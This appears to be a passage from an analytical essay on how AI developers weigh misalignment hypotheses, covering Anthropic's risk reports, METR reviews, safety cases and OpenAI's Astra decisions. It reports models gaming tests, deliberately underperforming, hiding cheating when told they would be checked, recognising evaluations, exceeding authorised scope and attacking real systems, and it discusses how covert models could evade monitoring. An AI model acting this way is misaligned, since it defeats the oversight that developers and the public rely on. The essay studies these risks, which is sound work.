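The requirement that threats be realistic matters most for a claim like hypothesis D, the previous section's one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. C is more plausible than D by these standards. Nobody has found a confirmed case of C, but experiments show that models can recognise tests and that this affects what they do. D has no evidence for it; someone can merely imagine it. These criteria don't give an exact cutoff, and people who disagree about C's probability may also disagree about whether it is realistic.

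If C is realistic, Gardiner's conditions make a fairly good case against full release. The probability of C is unreliable, and a loss of 1,000 would presumably be unacceptable. The condition about gains is the weakest, because people who need what the model could provide may care about it a great deal. The case against restricted deployment is weaker, since that option could bring 0.4 of the benefit and lose 20 under C. The probabilities can't settle whether a loss of 20 is unacceptable. That is a value judgement, and the people who would bear the loss may judge it differently from the company.

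## How have AI developers weighed competing hypotheses in practice?

Nobody has measured how likely hypotheses B and C are for a real model, so developers mostly state their conclusions in words such as "very low" or "somewhat likely". Anthropic has published the fullest account of how it reaches such conclusions, in reports from October 2025 and February, April and August 2026. In each, the company assessed whether a model's own misaligned actions could contribute to a later catastrophe.

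Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing severe risks, included commitments on misalignment that would apply only once a model passed a capability threshold. No model had yet reached it, so the October report was a practice exercise. The ratings since then are as follows.

| Report | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
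|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

### How the argument took shape

In the full October report, Anthropic (2025) offered strong reassurance about extended covert sabotage but less about one-off harmful acts. A long campaign gives observers more chances to notice something. If each act had an independent 10% chance of exposing the model, 50 acts would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it.

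Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) began with three claims, covering what earlier models and the training process would lead one to expect, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. These correspond to the three inputs to Bayes' rule: a prior, a test result and the test's sensitivity. Anthropic's broader *Risk Report*, from the same month, used the same claims about sabotage.

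Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, organised the evidence around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic gave priority to harms that could greatly raise the likelihood of a disaster caused by later, more powerful systems. It gave the example of a harm that increases the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half.

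The April report also listed five ways in which a model could become misaligned:

- Direct misalignment: training rewards a specific bad behaviour, and the model repeats it in similar situations. For example, it learns to write the expected test answers into its code, then does the same for users.
- Emergent misalignment: training rewards one kind of misbehaviour, perhaps a mild one, and the model generalises to other kinds.
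- Pretraining misalignment: the model picks up bad behaviour during its initial training, and later training fails to suppress it. Anthropic believes this is the root cause of blackmail by its models.
- Proxy misalignment: each training example looks harmless, but together they teach the wrong lesson, as in CoinRun.
- Deceptive alignment: the model reasons in ways that nobody can detect and deliberately produces harmless-looking data.

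Different evidence bears on each hypothesis. Direct and emergent misalignment should leave traces in the training tasks or data, so Anthropic screened the tasks beforehand and monitored the training. The screening found many faults, which staff fixed, but it missed others, and Anthropic hadn't measured how effective it was. In a separate check for tasks that reward gaining power or influence beyond the task itself, no task scored highly.

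Pretraining and proxy misalignment are harder to detect in training, but Anthropic expected them to do less damage because it saw no reason why the resulting behaviour would be strategic or consistent across contexts. Its main concern was that a situation that reliably triggers the bad behaviour could also be an opportunity to do great harm. It considered this rare but possible. This view is close to hypothesis B and rests mainly on judgement about how models generalise.

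Deceptive alignment is the closest to hypothesis C. To assess it, Anthropic relied partly on its experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign of coherent dangerous goals after release. It conceded that a model might avoid doing anything suspicious for many months because it could not risk getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it would have expected to see some intermediate failure first as a warning. But Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before.

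Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This is some evidence that training doesn't often produce such misalignment by accident, but the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were far less capable than Mythos Preview.

While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

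### Breaking the risk into parts

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides misalignment risk into parts and argues about each one separately. It defines an individual computation as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations that remains after safeguards.

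The first step divides this total by how the harm comes about:

total risk = risk through listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment.

Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause harm. The model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could plant flaws in code or training data that help later misaligned models. It could copy itself out of the company or run unsupervised inside it. It could also undermine other AI developers or governments. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI creates on purpose.

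The second step divides the risk through listed pathways by the kind of misalignment:

listed risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent.

"Known" means Anthropic has reason to think this form of misalignment exists, usually because it has seen examples. The two "unknown" terms cover only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways.

The third step treats each of these terms as a product:

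risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic's judgements can then be set out in a grid.

| | Known | Unknown pervasive | Unknown context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Very low | Low when combined with harm |
| Expected harm | Low | No separate rating | Low when combined with probability |
| Share not prevented | Low | Somewhat low | Low |

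The same formula fits the invented example. Under restricted deployment, B has a probability of 0.04, the loss without restrictions would be 5, and a tenth of that loss gets through. C has a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 1,000, and a fiftieth gets through. The expected losses are therefore

B: 0.04 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.02
C: 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 0.20.

C contributes ten times as much as B, although it is only a quarter as likely. The example assumes that the restrictions prevent 98% of the harm under C, which is generous. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If the restrictions in the example prevented half of the harm, C's probability would have to be 0.04% instead of 1% to keep its contribution at 0.20. When confidence in the safeguards is weak, the argument therefore depends mostly on the claim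 that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Without a rating for the harm, readers can't tell how unlikely it needs to be.

The quality of the evidence varies across the grid. For known misalignment, Anthropic has transcripts of what its models did. It concluded that the models were generally trying too hard to complete a task and had no broader harmful aim, but it acknowledged that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own cybersecurity tests.

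The company cites its experience with earlier models, its attempts to create misaligned ones, its monitoring of training and its alignment assessment as evidence against unknown pervasive misalignment. It makes similar but weaker arguments against context-dependent misalignment, which appears less often and so leaves less evidence to find. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

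The argument about prevention is that a model that tried to cause harm would probably try repeatedly, many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. In his commentary, Mowshowitz doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If such attempts didn't stand out, the monitoring would not catch them as dangerous, and the argument would fail.

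The terms outside the grid rest almost entirely on judgement. Anthropic argues that its list of eight pathways is good enough because it thought hard about what could go wrong and has a response to each item. Mowshowitz thinks this would be persuasive only if the pathways were like exam questions nobody had seen in advance. Anthropic planned for these eight, so its success with them is a poor guide to how it would handle a ninth.

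Anthropic argues that engineered misalignment would be difficult to plant undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz points out that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause much greater harm. He also objects that the threat model concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes, although much of the damage real systems had recently done was incidental. Anthropic's total therefore excludes harm from a well-meaning model's errors, however severe.

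### If a model could hide

Most of these arguments depend on another claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. If models lack these abilities, a misaligned one would probably have shown warning signs, so the absence of such signs is good evidence that a model is safe. However, a dangerous model with strong covert capabilities might leave the same record as a safe one.

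In the example, type C passes the alignment assessment 90% of the time because it recognises the test. Suppose it would pass only 5% of the time if it could not hide. The value of a pass as evidence then depends on how confident the company is that the model cannot hide.

| Confidence that the model cannot hide | Chance that type C passes | Probability of C after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1% |
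| 50% | 47.5% | 0.53% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 0.15% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.06% |

Strong confidence that the model cannot hide makes the pass far more informative. At 90% confidence, however, the probability of C is still 0.15%, and two-thirds of that comes from the case in which the model can hide. If such a model always recognised the same kind of test, further passes could not bring the probability much below 0.1%. Even with complete confidence, the pass would not lower it to 0.04%, the level at which full release becomes the company's best option.

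This also limits how much Anthropic's several arguments against pervasive misalignment strengthen one another. They rely on the records of earlier models, the monitoring of training and the alignment assessment, and a model that could deceive one of these might deceive the others. Anthropic acknowledges that if its claim about covert capabilities is false, many of its other claims fail too.

The evidence for the claim comes mainly from tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant facts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. These tests are sensible, but a model with strong covert capabilities could also do badly on them on purpose. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its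 researchers believe and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. It also accepts that a misaligned model could underperform to get itself deployed or to reduce monitoring of it.

In an experiment described in the August report, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to maximise its score by any available means, known as reward hacking. On one set of programming problems, the trained model cheated significantly less when the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that honesty was the desired behaviour. The same description had no significant effect on the model before this training. When told that someone would check for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide its cheating.

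The model still looked fairly well aligned in situations without a score or grader, and it showed no sign of wider misalignment. This resembles hypothesis B. Because the researchers produced the behaviour on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. It demonstrates that a model can learn to behave better when it knows what a test is for, which could make an assessment more likely to miss even fairly crude misconduct.

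Anthropic maintains that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment. It also considers it unlikely that its training has taught models to do well on the assessment without making them better aligned. Mowshowitz is less confident about both claims. He argues that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence more when a model is dangerous, and that developers tend to manage whatever they know they will measure. In a review included in the August report, Claude raised a similar concern about training that could affect the assessment.

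### What moved the rating

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had attacked real systems too.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the model to the open internet. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. These contained the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

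These cases fit more than one explanation. Nathan Calvin, a critic discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic told Congress that the cases were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar highlights Mythos 5's reasoning in one case. The model recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated.

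The model may have talked itself out of a correct suspicion by honest mistake, or because it has a habit of reasoning away obstacles to its task. Either way, it did something harmful in a situation it could plausibly encounter. A faulty set-up can explain how it got the opportunity, but not why it dismissed its suspicion.

The incidents also weaken any argument that relies on Anthropic noticing when something has gone wrong. According to a summary of Anthropic's account by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest case then known took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The January case went unnoticed for even longer. Nothing suggests that the models were hiding what they did, so these incidents were easier to catch than covert sabotage would be.

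Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring about the number of such incidents, but finding all four known cases is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search would miss. A search that caught only 47% of cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like.

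Anthropic wrote in the August report that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The rating could rise without a change to any term in the formula because the company had more reason to doubt the reasoning that produced the terms. For example, the Hugging Face attack had reduced its confidence in the argument from its deliberately misaligned models.

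Such doubt can matter more than the calculation itself. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%.

More than four-fifths of this total comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so making the original 0.1% more precise would hardly change it.

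Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty rules out "very low", though he is inclined to call the risk "medium". He also notes that Anthropic had already judged the risk from engineered misalignment to be "low", so the total could hardly be lower than that. More broadly, he complains that he knows of no strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium". Without them, outsiders can see which way Anthropic's opinion moved, but not whether its estimate of the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

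### Judging Model 2

The August rating also covered Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions trained in ordinary research. Anthropic's staff nonetheless used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, for generating data and as agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

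Before allowing internal use of Model 2, Anthropic held a review that was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from versions of the model saved earlier in training. As a precaution, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 on a small scale in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed the review but suggested that the main assessment should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since that use may be the greatest danger.

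Evidence from a checkpoint only partly applies to the finished model. The argument for Model 2's safety has a similar weakness, because it relies partly on the model resembling earlier models that had shown no severe pervasive misalignment. That resemblance is more convincing if the increase in capability was small.

The measurements differ on how large the gain was. On Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, though he suspects that this understates the gain. In CoBench, another Anthropic test, a model must find the underlying cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

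| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Leaving out problems that were easy for Mythos Preview lowers that model's score and may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is larger, at 12.5 points. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because, in words quoted by Axios, its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test that every recent model passes would not reveal a large jump in capability. The claim that Model 2 was a modest advance therefore rests more on broad indices and staff experience, and the claim that it was probably as safe as its predecessors rests partly on its being a modest advance.

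### What outside reviewers made of it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed several of these reports. METR and an internal Anthropic team could read every passage that the company had removed from the public version of the October 2025 report, and Anthropic asked both to say whether the removals were justified.

In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR accepted that the risk was very low, although it doubted how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It gave some weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

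That record is stronger evidence against some hypotheses than others. Suppose the company in the example had released its model after the first pass. Over several weeks of use, type A would cause no major incident, type B would avoid one with probability 0.3, and type C, which is waiting for a better opportunity, would avoid one with probability 0.9. Several weeks without a major incident would then lower the probability of B from 4% to about 1.2%, but that of C only from 1% to about 0.93%. The developer also has to release the model to collect this evidence.

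METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. The concern is that AI could speed up research so much that society or the developer loses control of the results, even if no model has bad aims. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but agreed with it because of evidence that had appeared since.

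Anthropic had given the reviewers additional non-public material. In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated version anticipated. The exchange led to a better argument for the same rating. It also showed that a developer can reach the correct rating with an inadequate argument, and such a developer may get the next rating wrong if the evidence is less favourable.

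METR also reviewed the August report, in two parts with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it checked the text. Mowshowitz summarises METR's position as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

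Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't find anything the developer overlooked in the transcripts. Their review is therefore a limited check on the claim that misaligned models would have shown detectable signs of misalignment.

Anthropic and METR disagreed over an early-warning threshold, which a model crosses if automating AI research doubles the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. Anthropic thought that AI was speeding up its work but had not yet doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not published.

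These two findings are compatible because Anthropic had set the threshold to give warning before the danger arrived, and it was most worried about a much faster process in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. But if the models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had missed a warning sign. The same could happen with misalignment, where the signs are harder to measure than the pace of research.

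### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI bases some of its judgements on whether it can rule out a hazard. In August 2026, it slowed the release of its model Astra because, as Axios reported, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. Some concern whether a model can reason about its situation and act stealthily well enough that the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control.

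When a developer says it cannot rule something out, it gives no estimate of how likely that thing is. In the invented example, the company could say this about hypothesis C at a probability of 0.1%, which would favour restricted deployment, or at 30%, which would favour refusing to deploy. Anthropic's ratings give more information about likelihood, but they depend on a long argument in which one mistaken claim can undermine many others. A capability threshold needs less of that argument, because a developer can act on it without first deciding whether the model has bad aims.

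The two approaches also differ when evidence is missing. If a test doesn't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, a developer that acts on what it cannot rule out must treat the model as though it might. Under Anthropic's method, the same gap is one uncertain term in a sum, and the other terms can still support a rating of "low". This avoids holding back a model over every unanswered question, but makes the rating only as reliable as the company's judgement of how much its tests could have missed.

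## What should happen when a hazard cannot be ruled out?

A developer that treats a model as dangerous until it can rule the danger out has accepted the burden of proof, meaning that it must produce enough evidence or lose the argument. Who bears this burden hardly matters when the evidence is strong, but it decides the outcome when the verdict is "undetermined".

In the invented example, the experts put the probability of hypothesis C between 0.1% and 3%, and restricted deployment is better than refusal only if that probability is below about 1.8%. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to show that the probability is below 1.8%, it fails because it can't exclude 3%, and the result is refusal. If critics have to show that it is above 1.8%, they fail because they can't exclude 0.1%, and the result is restricted deployment.

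The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the training records and the staff to test them, while an outside critic may have none of these. The developer also collects the revenue, and most of the people a disaster would harm had no say in the release. If critics had to prove danger, the developer would have an incentive to test as little as possible, since there would then be no bad results to cite against a release.

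The main objection is that nobody can exclude every danger a critic might imagine. Having to rule out Hypothesis D, the one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion, would block every model forever. A burden of proof therefore needs a standard for how much evidence is enough.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't set such a standard without making value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

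The release threshold falls as the possible loss grows. Two companies with identical test results for the same model could therefore disagree about whether it is safe enough if one wants to use it to draft letters and the other wants to connect it to a power grid.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the choice to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and although no single verdict on its purity would suit both uses, the same probability could inform both decisions. On this view, the people who test a model should report that C has a probability of 1%, and someone else should decide whether that is too high for a given use.

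Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, so the same question arises about that hypothesis. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a statement about it.

Heather Douglas (2000) found value judgements at an earlier stage, where Jeffrey's reply is harder to apply. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Counting them as tumours risks a false alarm, and not counting them risks missing a real danger.

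People who review AI transcripts face the same choice when a model does something harmful and they can't tell whether it was an honest mistake. Suppose reviewers at the invented company count every borderline transcript as a failure. Type A then passes the assessment 85% of the time instead of 95%, and type B passes 20% of the time instead of 40%. A pass lowers the probability that a model is type B from 9% to 2.3% rather than 4%, but three times as many harmless models fail.

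Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if the reviewers publish their rule and its error rates, because the decision-maker can then allow for them. It works less well if the reviewers report only that the model passed. A rating such as "low" is even harder to use, since it may combine an estimate of the danger with an opinion about how much danger is acceptable.

### Having to show it

A rule that requires a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument fails, the developer is not allowed to deploy the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this idea to how companies develop and deploy the most capable AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced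 safety cases in 1965. Makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted them.

Suppose only type C could cause a catastrophe, and the invented company wants to show that restricted deployment has at most a 0.1% chance of causing one. It could argue that the probability of C is at most 1% and that its restrictions would stop at least 90% of the catastrophes C would otherwise cause. Multiplying 1% by the remaining 10% gives 0.1%. If a reviewer thinks the probability of C might be as high as 3%, the restrictions have to stop about 97%. The reviewer can then see which step needs better evidence.

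Safety arguments are less tidy in practice. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how a team writing a safety case ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The team then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to harm to explain how the evidence fitted together.

A developer can be fairly confident that a system is safe and still be unable to show it. After the pass, the invented company is 99% confident that its model isn't type C. If 1,000 companies were in the same position, about 990 would have models that aren't type C, but none could show that the probability of C is below 0.1%, because they would all have the same evidence. A rule that required them to show this would stop all 1,000. Similarly, a developer who is 80% confident that a system is safe doesn't therefore have an 80% chance of being able to prove it.

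Whether this counts against the rule depends on the stakes. Stopping 990 acceptable releases to prevent ten disasters is worthwhile if each disaster is bad enough, and in the example it is. A more practical worry is that a company might release the model even though it failed to make its case, for fear of falling behind. The safety case would then have no effect on the decision, and staff would be under pressure to defend a choice their employer had already made.

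Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that in established industries, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They call a document that merely approves a finished product "paper safety".

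Feakins and colleagues object to the way AI researchers build safety cases. Researchers usually start a case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test an engine by firing birds into it, but when they argue that it is safe, they also rely on years of design decisions that made failure less likely. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards early, decide what level of risk is acceptable, change the training where necessary and keep revising the case until they retire the system.

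They also criticise a published example for supporting the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with test results, without arguing why those results establish it. Such an argument would have to address whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

The main reason for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in other fields. Feakins and colleagues point out that this reason no longer holds if AI developers borrow the name but leave out the methods. The methods may not transfer completely, though. An engineer can usually predict the effect of strengthening a fan blade, but a developer often can't predict the effect of changing the training data, because nobody designs a learned policy part by part. Careful training decisions are worth recording, but they are weaker evidence of safety than careful design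 decisions are for an engine.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for developers to make the safety argument earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

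The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of these measures. Developers would keep records that nobody can alter. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning. Finally, they would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if the rate passes a set limit. This last measure would catch a model that mentions being tested, but could miss one that recognises a test without saying so.

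According to 卜's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI recommends guarding against one-sided safety cases by having a team member who didn't write the case look for weaknesses in it and independently estimate the risk. The training team has to respond. The developer also needs a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. OpenAI was still implementing these recommendations when it published them. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't establish what a developer must show before deploying a model.

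### Doubt about capability and doubt about disposition

Since 2025, developers have dealt with several cases in which they couldn't rule out a hazard. They were unsure what the model could do in some of these cases and how it would behave in another.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added filters against a narrow range of requests about weapons and made the model's weights harder to steal. Weights are the values a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

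On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, the company must also reduce them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

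The finding therefore affected OpenAI's own work long before any customer could use Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Astra work had to move to more isolated computer systems, and a significant amount of it was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the cost of the monitored computation.

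One of OpenAI's monitoring rules puts the burden of proof on staff. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so the pause doesn't show what a "cannot rule out" finding alone would have led to.

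By 1 September further tests had resolved the doubt, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The company had spent 25 days taking precautions against a capability the model turned out to have. One case isn't enough to tell how often such precautions are necessary, and Anthropic had no comparable confirmation when it released Opus 4.

OpenAI still released Astra. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that the company believed its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The evidence included tests of disposition, in which OpenAI gave models difficult tasks and watched whether they tried to enter prohibited systems, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Astra stayed within its task, while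 the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests. This is a large improvement, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 30 and Astra passed them all, Astra's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

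| Decision | What the developer had found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out a dangerous capability | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out a dangerous capability | Paused some work and kept testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Confirmed the capability | Released it with limits on cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Observed misbehaviour in tests | Withheld it |

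These cases suggest that developers are more willing to release a model with a dangerous capability than one they have seen exceed its authority. A reasonable argument for this is that a developer can often put a barrier around a particular capability, as Anthropic did with its filters, while a tendency to exceed instructions can appear in any task and may weaken the barriers themselves. But four decisions by two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and commercial pressure or public criticism may have influenced any of them.

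A model can cause harm by its own choice only if it is both capable of the harmful act and disposed to do it. If a developer can show that the model is incapable, its disposition doesn't matter for that harm. Once tests confirm the capability, as they did for Astra, the safety argument depends entirely on disposition and safeguards. Misuse is different because a malicious user can cause harm with a capable model even if the model has no bad aims.

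Tests of capability and disposition both prove danger more easily than safety. A break-in to a well-defended system proves that the model is capable of one, and a model that exceeds its authority in a test will sometimes do so. If a model fails to break in, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have held back. If it behaves well, the test may not have included a situation that would lead it to misbehave. "Cannot rule out" findings are therefore common, and requiring complete certainty before any release would effectively ban releases.

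### Restriction as a middle course

Fudenberg and Liang analyse restriction as a choice about how much to tell an AI that may be misaligned. In their model, a designer decides which facts about patients to reveal before the AI advises on treatment. More information lets an aligned AI do more good and a misaligned one do more harm. The designer can trust the AI, distrust it or hedge. They recommend revealing facts that identify small groups with a high need for treatment, and keeping the remaining patients in one pool.

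The earlier treatment example, in which doctors know that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients, shows why this can work. Suppose that instead of revealing the full fact about each patient, the doctors reveal a narrower one that marks only a tenth of all patients, all of whom need the treatment. An honest AI says that the marked patients need it, so the doctors treat them and gain an average of 0.1 per patient across all patients. A lying AI can claim that none of the marked patients need it, but to match the known total it must then claim that 40 of every 90 unmarked patients do. This is less than half, so the doctors treat nobody and lose nothing.

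| What the doctors do | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: reveal the full fact | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Hedge: reveal the narrower fact | +0.1 | 0 |
| Distrust: reveal neither | 0 | 0 |

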